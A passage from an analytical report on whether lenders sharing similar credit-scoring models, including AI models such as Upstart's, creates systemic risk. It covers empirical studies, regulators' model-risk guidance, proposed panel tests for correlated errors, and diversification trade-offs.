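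They compared the company's machine-learning model with two versions of logistic regression, one using credit card records, as a bank might, and the other adding data from phones and online shopping. They measured how often each model rated a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, so random guessing would score 50%. Overall, the machine-learning model scored 64%, the regression with all the data 61%, and the regression with card records alone 59%.

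All three predicted less well after the rules changed, but the machine-learning score lost the least. Before the shock, its advantage over the bank-style model came mainly from the extra data, and afterwards the method mattered more. Gambacorta and colleagues suggest that machine learning can better capture complicated relationships between variables during stress. They acknowledge that the comparison was uneven because the company had trained its score on more data. But the regressions had the advantage of being tested on the same loans used to fit them.

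The result concerns how borrowers are ranked, so it doesn't contradict the failures of 2020. Suppose a model gives two groups of borrowers PDs of 2% and 4%, and a shock doubles their actual default rates to 4% and 8%. The model still ranks the groups correctly, but losses are twice the forecast. The company had made all the loans in the test before the shock, so the study can't show how well the score would have worked for choosing new borrowers afterwards.

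Ranking borrowers well didn't keep lending steady either, because the company raised its cut-off when credit conditions worsened (third row of the first table). Gambacorta and colleagues also report that many sole proprietors defaulted because lenders suddenly stopped renewing their credit. This is one step of the feedback loop described earlier, though here a change in regulation started it. The company's default rate returned to its earlier level within about a year, so any loop there died out.

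Models can also steady lending by replacing collateral. Gambacorta and colleagues estimate that in China, a 10% change in house prices is associated with a change of about 10% in banks' secured lending to companies and 5% in their lending to small and medium-sized ones. They found no statistically detectable link between house prices and lending to small firms by large technology companies, which rely on data instead of collateral. If that held in a property slump, a lender using sales and payment records could keep lending to a healthy shop whose building had lost value.

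This would make lending less sensitive to house prices, but not necessarily less sensitive to the economy. When the furniture maker's export orders fell, its sales fell at once, but its workshop might have kept its value for months. A bank with a claim on the workshop might have renewed the loan, while a lender that tracked sales in real time might have refused. The Chinese estimates also cover different periods for different lenders, and neither period included a nationwide collapse in house prices.

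### When the same score stops meaning the same thing

American mortgages before 2008 show that a model can fail because lenders change their behavior, even if the economy hasn't changed. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (2015), Rajan, Seru and Vig found that as lenders sold more of their loans to investors, they had less reason to find out anything about borrowers beyond the few recorded facts investors used to price loans, such as the credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Models fitted to older loans then predicted too few defaults on the new ones.

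Suppose half of the applicants with a certain score have secure jobs and a 4% PD, and the other half have insecure jobs and a 12% PD. A lender that plans to keep its loans asks about jobs and approves only the first half. A model trained on its records predicts a 4% PD for this score. If the lender then starts selling its loans and stops asking about jobs, it approves both halves, and 8% of them default. That is twice the predicted rate, although no applicant has become riskier.

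Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues looked for this loss of care around a FICO score of 620 in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (2010). Loans just above 620 were easier to sell than loans just below it. Among loans with little paperwork, those just above 620 defaulted more often, despite the borrowers' slightly better scores. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders had checked these borrowers less carefully because they expected to sell the loans. Another possible explanation is that lenders had their own rule of checking borrowers below 620 more closely, whether or not they meant to sell the loans. Under both explanations, many lenders changed how carefully they checked borrowers at the same score.

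This is close to the problem of shared models, because lenders had the same kind of score and buyers rewarded all of them for relying on it. Even a lender that built a better model would have had no reason to use it. But the main cause was a change in incentives, so replacing one shared score with several would not have fixed the problem while investors ignored everything but the scores.

Newer methods don't remove the problem. According to regreport.info's *Paper implies ‘significant source of risk’ for lenders (especially fintechs)* (2020), Hua Kiefer and Tom Mayock studied both traditional and machine-learning models in a paper for the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures US bank deposits. They saw unstable models as a risk for any lender that relies heavily on them to approve loans. A more recent example is the inflation of credit scores in 2020, which changed what a given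 score meant for all lenders at once.

### One model, 83 lenders

None of these studies follows lenders known to use the same AI model through a change in the economy. Upstart's own reports come closest. Its partner banks and credit unions keep many of the safer loans made with its model, while institutional investors buy most of the riskier ones.

US interest rates rose quickly in 2022, and Upstart's business shrank. Its chief executive, Dave Girouard, called the contraction "a feature of our platform, not a bug". The company had 83 lenders under contract in November. Upstart (2022) said it was approving about 40% fewer applicants than it would have a year earlier, at interest rates about 8 percentage points higher.

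Upstart (2023) reported that lending on the platform continued to fall and was 62% lower in the fourth quarter than a year before. Its conversion rate, the number of loans made divided by the number of people who asked for a rate, fell from 24% to 11%. That change alone would have cut lending by 54%. Conversion also depends on whether people accept the offers they get. A 40% drop in approvals alone would have lowered the rate to about 14%, so people turning down offers because they were more expensive may explain much of the remaining drop to 11%.

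It is hard to say how much of this came from the model. *Update on Upstart's Credit Performance and Funding Model* (Girouard, 2022) explained in August that some lenders and investors had become more afraid of losses and had paused or cut their lending. But Upstart had also set the model to assume two more years of a slowing economy, with higher unemployment, which raised the estimated risk for all its partners at once. Investors' demands, lenders' caution and the model all pushed toward less lending, and lenders without AI also faced higher interest rates.

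The same update contains a mild case of shared mispricing. Girouard expected 12 of the quarterly batches of loans sold to institutional investors since 2018 to beat their target returns and five to fall short. Government payments held down defaults in 2020, and defaults rose when the payments ended in late 2021. Every investor in a given batch relied on the same model to account for that change. But Girouard expected all the batches that banks had kept to meet or beat their targets, so if the company's own forecasts are right, the error mainly affected investors, not banks.

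Upstart responded by making the model react faster. The company created a monthly index of how much the economy was raising or lowering defaults, after allowing for changes in the borrowers and in the model. In early 2023 Upstart described a significant upgrade to the model's ability to respond to the economy. This should shorten the delay that hurt automated car lending, but a single reading of the economy can now change decisions at every partner.

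Upstart had also given up an outside check on changes to its model. A 2020 agreement with the CFPB required it to notify the regulator before making significant changes. In April 2022, Upstart wanted to add many new variables, which the regulator needed time to review. Upstart asked to end the agreement so that it could change the model without waiting for approval.

### A false alarm in 2025

In the third quarter of 2025, the faster model tightened lending, which turned out to be unnecessary. Upstart's index had risen modestly in July and August, and the model approved fewer people and charged more in response. Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) records that conversion fell from 23.9% to 20.6%. The index then went back down. Girouard said the model might have been "overreacting", but thought this was better than reacting too little.

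Neither a lack of funding nor weak demand can explain the lower conversion rate, because Upstart had more funding than it could use and applications were at their highest in over three years. Part of the reason the model was stricter was a rise in early repayments, which reduces the interest that lenders earn.

| | Fourth quarter of 2022 | Third quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in conversion rate | 24% to 11% over a year | 23.9% to 20.6% over a quarter |
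| Change in lending | Down 62% in value over a year | Up 15% in number of loans over a quarter |
| Funding | Scarce | More than enough |
| Likely causes | The model, lenders, investors and higher rates | Mostly the model |

The platform still made about 428,000 loans, more than in the previous quarter. With the earlier conversion rate and the same number of requests, it would have made about 497,000. So the model's stricter credit decisions reduced the total by roughly 69,000 loans, or 14%.

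Paul Gu, Upstart's chief technology officer, said that the tightening reflected real volatility in the economy, the design of the model, and chance variation in the data it used. He expected recent changes to halve the unwanted month-to-month swings. Pooling ten equal lenders' data in one model would leave the market as a whole with about the same random error as if each lender judged the economy from its own repayments. Each separate lender would have only a tenth of the data and therefore more random error, but the errors would partly cancel across the market. If the shared model's design makes it react too strongly, however, the overreaction affects every lender that uses the model and does not average out.

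Other lenders don't seem to have made the same mistake. American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) quotes an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies who found the tightening "in contrast to the overall market". Some of the people Upstart turned away could therefore have borrowed elsewhere. If a model used for 5% of a market's lending cuts that lending by 14%, the market shrinks by at most 0.7%. If the model were used for half the market, the same cut could shrink the market by 7%, and the borrowers it turned away would have fewer other lenders to try.

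### Which evidence bears most directly on shared models?

The table ranks the episodes by how clearly the lenders used the same model and how well the model's effect can be separated from other causes.

| Evidence, most direct first | What the lenders had in common | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Upstart, 2025 | One AI model | A small change that lasted a few months |
| Upstart, 2022 | One AI model | Funding fell and interest rates rose at the same time |
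| US mortgages before 2008 | Credit scores and buyers' rules | Lenders' incentives changed too |
| Ben-David and colleagues | A platform and similar sources of funding | No sign of a shared model, and the cause is disputed |
| Khoei | Automated approval, perhaps with some of the same vendors | The lenders' systems may have had little in common |
| Gambacorta and colleagues | Not applicable, since there was only one lender | No evidence about how lenders move together |

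The most direct evidence, Upstart's figures, is also among the least rigorous. The company presented them to investors to explain its results, with no comparison group of similar lenders that used other models. The more rigorous studies are about automation, funding or incentives, and were not designed to measure the effect of lenders sharing models.

On present evidence, model-based lending can swing sharply, but it doesn't always swing more than lending by people. The car lenders' software tightened too little in 2020, and Upstart's model tightened too much in 2025. Each system had a delay or an overreaction built in, which would have mattered more if most of the market had used that system.

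A researcher could run a stronger test using the method that Behn and colleagues used to study German capital rules. Some banks make personal loans both through Upstart and under their own criteria. The researcher could compare the two kinds of loan at the same bank, for similar borrowers, just before and just after Upstart recalibrates its model. If lending through the platform fell at many banks in the same week while their other lending held steady, the shared model would be the most likely cause.

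## Can supervisors see correlated credit models?

Bank supervisors can demand records that outside researchers rarely get, including a bank's models, forecasts and loan decisions, so they are best placed to find out whether lenders' models fail together. But the rules they work under mostly concern how each bank manages its own models, and models that pass inspection individually can still share an error.

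### What American examiners check

On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, divides validation into three parts. A bank checks whether the model's design makes sense, compares its output with what later happened, and keeps monitoring it as customers and markets change. For a credit model, comparing output with what happened mostly means comparing predicted probabilities of default (PDs) with actual defaults.

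The guidance also recommends looking at model risk in aggregate, but only across the models inside one bank. It lists "reliance on common assumptions, data, or methodologies" as one source of aggregate risk. A bank might discover that its card and car-loan models both depend on the same bureau score, but the guidance doesn't recommend checking whether its competitors depend on that score too.

A bank that uses a vendor's model may not get the code, the data or the method. Under the guidance, the bank should still understand the design and test the model's performance, usually on its own loans. That test is weak for a small bank. Suppose 200 banks use the same model for 1,000 loans each, and the model predicts an average PD of 2% when the true figure is 2.5%. A typical bank expects 20 defaults and gets 25. Even if the model were right, a bank would see 25 or more about 15% of the time, so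 it has little reason to complain. Across all 200 banks, though, about 5,000 loans default against a forecast of 4,000. If the model were right and borrowers defaulted independently, the total would rarely differ from the forecast by more than about 125.

A supervisor that pooled the banks' validation results would therefore see an error that each bank could barely detect alone. The supervisor would still have to work out whether the model was flawed or the economy had a bad year. Comparing the results with those for loans that other models assessed in the same year would help it tell the difference.

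The guidance has limited force. The regulators expect it to matter most for banks with over $30 billion in assets. Examiners won't criticize a bank just for not following it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the notice that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) sent to the national banks it supervises, also withdrew the agency's 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models.

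The guidance excludes simple rules with no statistical theory behind them, which may include some of the automated systems that approved car loans in 2020. It also excludes generative and agentic AI (agents are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). It still covers gradient boosting and other conventional machine learning. So if a language model extracts an applicant's income from pay slips and passes it to a scoring formula, the guidance covers only the formula. A careful bank would check both, since the guidance counts the quality of inputs as part of a model's risk.

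The guidance also lets a bank with an urgent need use a model before validating it, subject to extra limits and monitoring. This is sensible for a single bank that has lost its vendor, but if a whole market loses the same vendor, many banks could be using the same unvalidated replacement within days.

### Examiners start asking about AI

In April the regulators said they would soon ask banks for information about their use of AI. Banks still had to deal with the risks in the meantime, as Stanley (2026) pointed out in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*. By June, examiners had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people who said regulators were stepping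 up efforts to contain AI risks.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for artificial intelligence.) The full text (OCC, 2026) is aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems and names credit decisions among the uses that examiners may review. It suggests stronger controls where a failure would do more harm, however sophisticated the technology is.

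Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the framework creates no new requirements for banks. It also lists concentrations among what a bank's internal AI reports may include. If examiners collected those reports from many banks, they could at least see which banks rely on the same supplier. But the OCC says the framework doesn't imply that a bank must add up its AI risk, even internally.

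According to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), state agencies also supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers for AI examinations. Many of these banks are small, so together they account for much less than 79% of lending, but small banks are also the most likely to buy a credit model rather than build one. If the states all asked the same questions and combined the answers, they could identify which banks share vendors in the part of the market where sharing is probably most common.

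Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some tools for making sure AI systems operate safely. Those tools may well work for a badly run model at one bank, but they may be less effective for an error that many well-run banks share.

### Britain's principles and the EU's AI Act

The PRA published five model-risk principles for British banks in 2023. They cover how a bank lists and ranks its models, who is responsible for them, how it develops and uses them, how it validates them independently, and what it does about their weaknesses. The principles apply to models built with any technology, so unlike the American guidance, they have no gap for generative AI.

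Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote to Parliament that the PRA had deliberately included factors relevant to AI in its principles and would build on them in 2026. Her letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), also describes two meetings in October 2025 at which the PRA discussed AI with the chief risk officers of large firms. The topics included explaining a model's output, overfitting (when a model learns quirks of its training data), validation and monitoring. A bank can address all of these without knowing anything about its competitors' models.

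The EU's AI Act classifies AI that assesses people's creditworthiness or sets their credit scores as high-risk. This doesn't include AI for detecting fraud or for lending to companies. The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works and make human oversight possible. Developers of credit-scoring systems can assess their own compliance. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

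The Act's main purpose here is to protect applicants, and it regulates each system separately. Developers have to register high-risk systems in an EU database, but private lenders don't have to register which systems they use. The database could therefore show that a scoring system exists, but not how many lenders use it. The technical documents might be more useful, because a supervisor that obtained them for several competing systems could check whether the developers had used the same training data.

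### What the Financial Stability Board would count

In its October 2025 report, the Financial Stability Board set out indicators that authorities could use to monitor AI. It distinguishes direct indicators, which measure a vulnerability itself, from proxies, which stand in for something nobody can measure yet. It doesn't label each indicator of supplier dependence as direct or proxy, but most seem to be direct. The table applies the distinction and adds what each indicator would miss about credit models.

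| Indicator of supplier dependence | Type | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firms' AI applications that come from outside suppliers | Direct | Which of them affect credit decisions |
| Incidents at AI suppliers that firms report | Direct | Wrong estimates that nobody has noticed |
| Registers of critical AI services and their suppliers | Direct | Whether two suppliers' models make the same errors |
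| Number of critical services that depend on one supplier or on closely connected ones | Direct | How large a shared error would be |
| Number of systemically important firms that rely on outside AI for critical operations | Direct | Groups of smaller lenders with the same model |
| Relative cost and performance of widely used AI services | Proxy for how easily a firm could switch | Whether the replacement has the same blind spots |

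The fourth indicator improves on an ordinary concentration index by grouping connected suppliers. A supervisor could use it to count VantageScore and the three credit bureaus that co-own it as one group instead of four separate firms.

British surveys provide examples of such indicators. Outside suppliers implemented 33% of the AI uses that financial firms reported in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. The three most common model suppliers made up 44% of those that firms named, up from 18%. Both increases suggest growing dependence, but firms rated only about 16% of the outside implementations as highly material. The figures also cover all uses of AI, not just credit.

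Even the simplest indicator, the count of shared models, lacks a consistent definition. Some firms that buy a model and modify it report it as an outside model, while others report it as internal. The count might therefore miss a lender that built its model on a card network's payments model.

The Board says direct indicators of correlated behavior, such as stress-test results or a measure of how AI models interact, are "not currently available", and it offers three proxies instead.

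The first is the number of firms that use each popular pre-trained model, along with the model's features and training data. This is the most useful of the three for credit, but it amounts to a more detailed list of suppliers. The research on language models shows that models from different companies can make many of the same mistakes, and that models built from the same parts can differ.

The second proxy is a statistical link between the use of AI and movements in asset prices. The Board cites a working paper that found changes in trading volume and price swings during ChatGPT outages. Most loans have no daily price, so a similar study of credit would need data on daily approvals. If approvals fell at 40 lenders while a scoring vendor was offline for an afternoon, that would show how many lenders depend on the vendor, but not whether its scores are accurate.

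The third is how much AI decides without human involvement, including in credit. More automation means fewer people could stop a shared error, but it doesn't show that such an error exists.

The Board acknowledges that authorities have little data. Its early-2025 survey drew 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organization. Few collected any data on AI and correlated behavior, and some of those only asked firms to rank herding against other risks. A bank can only guess at that ranking, because it can't see its competitors' models.

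Fewer than half of the authorities collected monitoring data every year, and none collected it more often. Upstart's model tightened and then began to relax within a few months in 2025, so an annual survey could have missed the whole episode.

### The call for AI stress tests

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee of Britain's House of Commons said that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms' conduct, must run stress tests specifically for AI to prepare firms for "AI-driven market shocks". It also criticized the authorities for taking a "wait and see" approach.

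Breeden rejected that description in her reply on 1 April, but agreed that stress tests and scenarios are valuable for understanding AI. She said the Bank was studying how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and financial markets, so that its wider stress tests would cover those outcomes. It was also adding AI scenarios to its tests of cyberattacks and operational failures, and working with other countries' authorities to simulate AI agents that trade in financial markets and find out when they might all buy or sell together.

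The third comes closest to testing shared models because it examines how AI systems behave as a group, but it concerns trading. None of the three would run different lenders' credit models on the same borrowers. The Bank's Artificial Intelligence Consortium is, however, studying both credit risk assessment and dependence on a few model suppliers.

The committee also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies as critical third parties by the end of 2026, which would put their services to financial firms under the regulators' oversight. The Treasury had designated none by the time of Breeden's letter. The regime is meant for services whose failure or disruption could threaten financial stability. That description fits a cloud outage better than a scoring model that keeps running but produces wrong scores.

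Ordinary bank stress tests don't reveal correlated credit models either. Losses rise at all the banks together because they all face the same hypothetical recession, so the results can't separate the effects of similar models from those of the recession. The tests also mostly cover loans the banks have already made, not the new applicants they would turn away.

### Comparing PDs on the same borrowers

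The nearest thing to a test of correlated credit models is a regular benchmarking exercise for IRB banks, though it has a different purpose. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which helps coordinate bank supervision in the EU, runs the exercise. Banks report their PDs for borrowers on a common list, mainly large companies, other banks and governments. Several banks usually lend to each of these borrowers, so supervisors can compare estimates of the same risk.

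The exercise is best at finding outliers. If four banks put a company's PD at about 1% and a fifth puts it at 0.3%, supervisors are likely to ask whether the fifth is holding too little capital. If all five put it at 1%, their agreement looks reassuring, even though EU law tells supervisors to pay attention to unusually low as well as unusually high diversity, and not to correct banks in ways that cause herd behavior.

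Similar estimates from different banks are reassuring only if they match actual default rates, which is hard to check for large borrowers because they rarely default. Suppose all the banks put the average probability of default for 1,000 companies at 0.5% a year, so they expect five defaults a year. If the true figure is 0.75%, there is still about a one-in-four chance of five or fewer defaults in a given year. It could therefore take many years to find out that every bank's estimate was too low.

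Supervisors could get an answer much sooner from household loans because there are so many of them. But the banks report these loans by groups of borrowers, so a supervisor can't see whether two models misjudge the same person.

### One panel for every lender

A supervisor could extend the idea to household credit by giving every lender the same applications. It might take applications from 20,000 past borrowers whose repayment records are known, remove the names, and have each lender run them through its current model. The lender would return the score, the probability of default and the decision at its present cut-off. A 20-year-old scorecard and a new AI model would go through the same test, which suits the many authorities that prefer technology-neutral rules. If a lender uses a language model, it should run each application several times, since the answers can vary between runs.

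In a small precedent from hiring, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues ran the same applicants through hundreds of one vendor's models. In credit, the panel would have to cover models from different companies, so a supervisor would have to run it.

Suppose that 10,000 of the people on the panel repaid their loans, and that each of two lenders wrongly refuses 1,000 of them, or 10%. If the lenders' errors were unrelated, they would both refuse about 100 of the same people. Instead, the supervisor counts 600:

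| | Lender B approves | Lender B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Lender A approves** | 8,600 | 400 |
| **Lender A refuses** | 400 | 600 |

Solving Gorbett and colleagues' formula for the correlation, with the same error rate p at both lenders and a share s of good applicants whom both wrongly refuse, gives:

(s − p²) / (p(1 − p))

In this example, the correlation is (0.06 − 0.01)/0.09, or 0.56. With 10,000 people, chance would rarely move the result by more than about 0.02. With a panel of 500, chance could easily move it by 0.09, enough to hide a weak correlation.

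A correlation of 0.56 doesn't prove that the lenders share a model, because some good applicants are hard for any model to recognize. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 have very short credit histories. Each lender refuses 55% of them and 5% of everyone else, which again makes 1,000 refusals. Even if the lenders' errors are unrelated within each group, they will refuse about 325 of the same people, and the correlation will be 0.25.

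Comparing many pairs of lenders would help separate the two causes. If pairs with no vendor in common had a typical correlation of 0.25 and pairs with the same vendor had 0.56, the shared vendor would probably explain the difference. The supervisor would still have to check that lenders with the same vendor didn't also have similar cut-offs and customers.

### Adding a recession to the panel

The second version of the panel would describe the same people after a shock. Some might have lost a tenth of their income, and others might have higher card balances or a missed payment. Models that use economic data, as Upstart's does, would also receive the unemployment and interest rates of a recession.

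Suppose three lenders each refuse 10% of the good applicants in normal conditions and 30% in the stressed version. The number of people who can't borrow from any of them depends on how much their refusals overlap:

| Version of the panel | Refused by each lender | Refused by all three if decisions are unrelated | Refused by all three if models are identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
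| Stressed | 3,000 | 270 | 3,000 |

The supervisor should count the people whom every lender refuses, since pairwise correlations don't determine that number. It should also compare how much each lender tightens between the two versions. A lender that tightens too little may be about to make bad loans, as the automated car lenders did in 2020. If every lender tightens sharply at once, a slump is likely to get worse.

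Comparing refusals alone would not reveal shared mispricing, because lenders can approve the same people using default probabilities that are all too low. To test for this, the panel needs people who borrowed just before a real recession. Suppose 6% of them defaulted, and ten lenders' models predict 4% on average, with a spread between lenders of about half a percentage point. If the ten errors were unrelated and centered on zero, their average would usually be within about 0.3 points of zero. An average error of 2 points is therefore strong evidence that the models' errors have something in common.

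But that evidence comes from one recession. A supervisor would need data from many different shocks to estimate r, the ten-lender example's term for the share of error that lenders have in common from year to year. Models that lenders trained on records from that recession will also look better than they are.

### What a panel would miss

The first difficulty is privacy. Detailed financial records can identify people even without their names, and vendors won't want competitors to learn how their models respond. Lenders could run the test on their own machines and send only the results to the supervisor, but they would still need the applications. Invented applicants avoid this problem, but nobody knows whether they would have repaid, so the test could show only whether lenders agree, not whether their decisions are wrong.

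Repayment records exist only for people who got a loan. A panel of real people drawn from those records would leave out anyone whom every lender turned away, so it would probably understate systemic exclusion.

In another way, the panel would make lenders look too similar. It would give every model the same facts, removing one of the main reasons that lenders' decisions differ in practice. A bank may know how a customer has used a current account for ten years, for example, and a panel can't include that for every bank. The supervisor could ask each bank to run its model on its own customers with and without the extra data, to measure the difference.

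Testing with a panel of clean, prepared data would also have missed the 2022 Equifax error, which arose on the live server that calculated the scores. A scoring formula could pass the test and still receive faulty attributes later that day. Catching such errors requires constant checks on the data feeds.

Lenders might also behave differently because they know they are being tested. If the panel of applications stayed the same every year, they could tune their models to it, much as Barr expects banks to copy the Fed's stress-test models. The supervisor could change the applications each year and compare the results with a sample of real decisions.

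Penalties for similarity would also be easy to evade, because a lender can lower its measured correlation without changing its model. Suppose two lenders use identical models and refuse the same 1,000 good applicants. One of them then approves 500 of those at random and refuses 500 other good applicants. The correlation falls from 1 to 0.44, but both lenders' estimated default probabilities are as wrong as before. Correlation measurements are therefore more useful for deciding where to investigate than for setting targets that lenders must meet.

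The stressed version can include only shocks its designers have thought of. In early 2020, they might have tried lower incomes and more missed payments. They probably wouldn't have tried a slump in which government support pushed credit scores up.

Finally, staff make some of a lender's credit decisions. If they review 20% of applications and reverse a quarter of the model's recommendations, they change 500 decisions on a panel of 10,000, which is half the number of applications the model refused in the example. Sending some of the panel through the full process, including staff review, would show whether staff make lenders' decisions more or less correlated, but it would be slow and expensive. No version of the test would show whether a lender has the money to lend, so the online lenders that stopped lending in March 2020 might have passed it in February.

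## Would requiring different models help?

If a supervisor found that lenders' models were failing together, it could require lenders to use different ones. That might make the system safer, but some lenders would have to give up the best model available, which could make those lenders less safe. Economists have studied the same conflict in banks' investments, where each bank can reduce its own risk by holding the same mix of assets as its competitors.

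### Safe banks and a safe system

Supervisors usually encourage banks to diversify, since a bank with many kinds of asset is less likely to fail when one kind does badly. But *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (Wagner, 2010) showed that diversification also makes banks more alike, so they are more likely to fail together.

*How dark is the dark side of diversification?* (Cadenas, Gzyl and Park, 2020) gives formulas for Wagner's model that make it easy to work through an example. Suppose one bank lends only to farms and another only to shops. At the end of the year, each portfolio is worth anything from zero to $100 million, with every value equally likely, and the two values are unrelated. A bank fails if its portfolio is worth less than $10 million. Each bank can reduce its own risk of failing by swapping part of its portfolio with the other.

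| Share of its portfolio that each bank swaps | Chance that a given bank fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 1.1% |
| 25% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 2% | 2% |

In the bottom row, the banks hold identical portfolios. Each is one-fifth as likely to fail as before, but a double failure is twice as likely.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a double failure is than a single one. Without a swap, exactly one bank fails in 18% of years and both fail in 1%. With identical portfolios, both fail in 2% of years and one never fails alone, so identical portfolios are worse than no swap only if a double failure costs more than 18 times as much as a single one. If it costs between 4 and 46 times as much, the 25% swap is better than either, because the banks get most of the protection and still differ a good deal.

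If the banks considered only their own safety, they would go beyond 25%, since each could lower its risk further by swapping more. *Efficient Asset Allocations in the Banking Sector and Financial Regulation* (Wagner, 2009) explains why this is a problem for regulators. A bank's assets determine when it will get into trouble, and its trouble does more damage if other banks are weak at the time, but the bank doesn't bear that extra damage.

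Banks have some reason to differ even without a requirement. Investors who have to sell assets when everyone else is selling get a poor price, and Wagner shows in *Systemic liquidation risk and the diversity-diversification trade-off* that this can lead them to give up some diversification. Capponi and Weber (2019) find in *Systemic Portfolio Diversification* that banks have a stronger incentive to hold different assets when some have borrowed more heavily than others.

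Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011), in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, studied how a regulator could reduce the risk of multiple bank failures. In their simulations, the expected cost of such failures depended largely on how much risk the banks took and how much their holdings differed. A regulator could calculate both from individual banks' holdings and reward banks for diversifying in different ways. Beale and colleagues suggest that this might make the system more stable and reduce the capital that banks need.

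Cadenas and colleagues object that the conflict depends on how the regulator measures risk. If the regulator adds the two banks' portfolios together, the total falls below $20 million in 2% of years whether the banks hold different assets or identical ones. A regulator that used value-at-risk would usually find that diversification had lowered risk, and might reduce the banks' capital requirements. Wagner's argument implies raising them. But adding the portfolios counts one bank's surplus against the other's losses. A healthy bank doesn't repay a failed competitor's depositors, so the chance that both banks fail seems the better measure.

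Sharing a credit model is like swapping assets, except that it makes a lender safer only if the shared model is more accurate than its own. The closest match to the bottom row is an ensemble, which Hedden and Raghavan found can outperform the separate models it combines. If all lenders use the same ensemble, they get better estimates but are wrong at the same time. A lender could instead give most of the weight to its own model and the rest to its competitors' models, which is closer to the 25% swap.

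### Limits on one vendor's share

The simplest rule would limit how much of a market's lending can depend on one vendor's model, perhaps to 25%. The market would then need at least four vendors. If the four have equal shares and unrelated errors, the typical error of the whole system is half what it would be with one vendor. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the reduction is only 8%. In that case, the limit increases the system's typical error if the four models' typical error is more than about 8% larger than the single vendor's.

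That could easily happen, because a limit restricts the vendor that most lenders prefer, possibly for its accuracy. Somebody also has to decide which lenders must leave. If the vendor decides, it will probably keep its largest customers, leaving small lenders with a weaker model. A vendor could also get around the limit by licensing its model to other firms that sell it under their own names.

A less intrusive approach is to remove rules that require all lenders to use the same supplier, as American mortgage regulators have done by accepting a second credit score. Lenders can then choose another supplier if they think it is good enough, though they may all stay with the same one.

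Limits on relying on a single supplier make more sense for outages than for scoring errors, because two cloud companies are unlikely to go offline at the same time, while two scores built from the same credit files can easily be wrong about the same borrower. *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors* (Alexander, 2026) reports that clearing houses, the firms that stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets, are being pushed to use more than one cloud company.

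### Several models from one dataset

Vendors that train on the same records can still produce models that make different mistakes. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Lee Cohen, Jon Kleinberg and Omer Reingold work out when one dataset can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same person. Loan applications are one of their examples.

Whether requiring different models would help depends on where the mistakes come from. Training often involves random choices, such as which records to use for each decision tree, and a number called the seed determines those choices. If only a few seeds produce a model that misjudges a particular seasonal worker, lenders that train on the same data with different seeds will seldom all be wrong about that worker. If the data misrepresents seasonal workers, nearly every seed will produce a model that misjudges them.

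The simplest method is to divide the data. Three lenders with 30,000 loan records between them could each train a model on a separate 10,000. If a model trained on 10,000 records has a 10% chance of misjudging a particular applicant, there is only a 0.1% chance that all three will. The drawback is that each model learns from only a third of the records. But in one idealized setting, the worst-case guarantee is better for two models trained on separate halves of the data than for one model trained on all of it and used twice.

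The idealized setting assumes a perfect rule for telling good borrowers from bad ones. Credit has no such rule, because two people with identical files can have different luck. If one of them loses a job and defaults, every lender that approved the loan was wrong, whatever data it used. Without a perfect rule, two lenders that are each wrong about 10% of applicants could both be wrong about the same applicants in anywhere from 1% to 10% of cases, even if they divided the data.

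Lenders can also keep all the data and change only the seed. Cohen and colleagues show that this works for very consistent training methods. With a given seed, such a method makes the same prediction about a particular applicant for almost any dataset drawn from the same population.

To see why, imagine a table with a row for each seed and a column for each possible dataset. Each cell records whether the model is right about the applicant. If the method is consistent, each row is almost entirely right or almost entirely wrong. Suppose a share q of all the cells are wrong. At most 2q of the rows can be mostly wrong, since more than half the cells in such a row are wrong. Lenders that pick their rows at random will therefore seldom all pick bad ones. For k lenders, the chance that all of them are wrong is at most:

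(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

Here ρ is the chance that training on two datasets with the same seed gives different predictions. The limit holds for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of possible datasets. With three lenders, q = 5% and ρ = 0.01%, the limit is 0.11³, or about 0.13%, for at least 99% of datasets. If the three lenders shared one model, they would all be wrong 5% of the time.

The amount of data needed to make a method this consistent grows roughly with 1/ρ², which in this example means multiplying it by tens of millions. Cohen and colleagues conclude that dividing the data is more practical unless the lender needs consistency for some other reason.

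### Borrowers missing from the data

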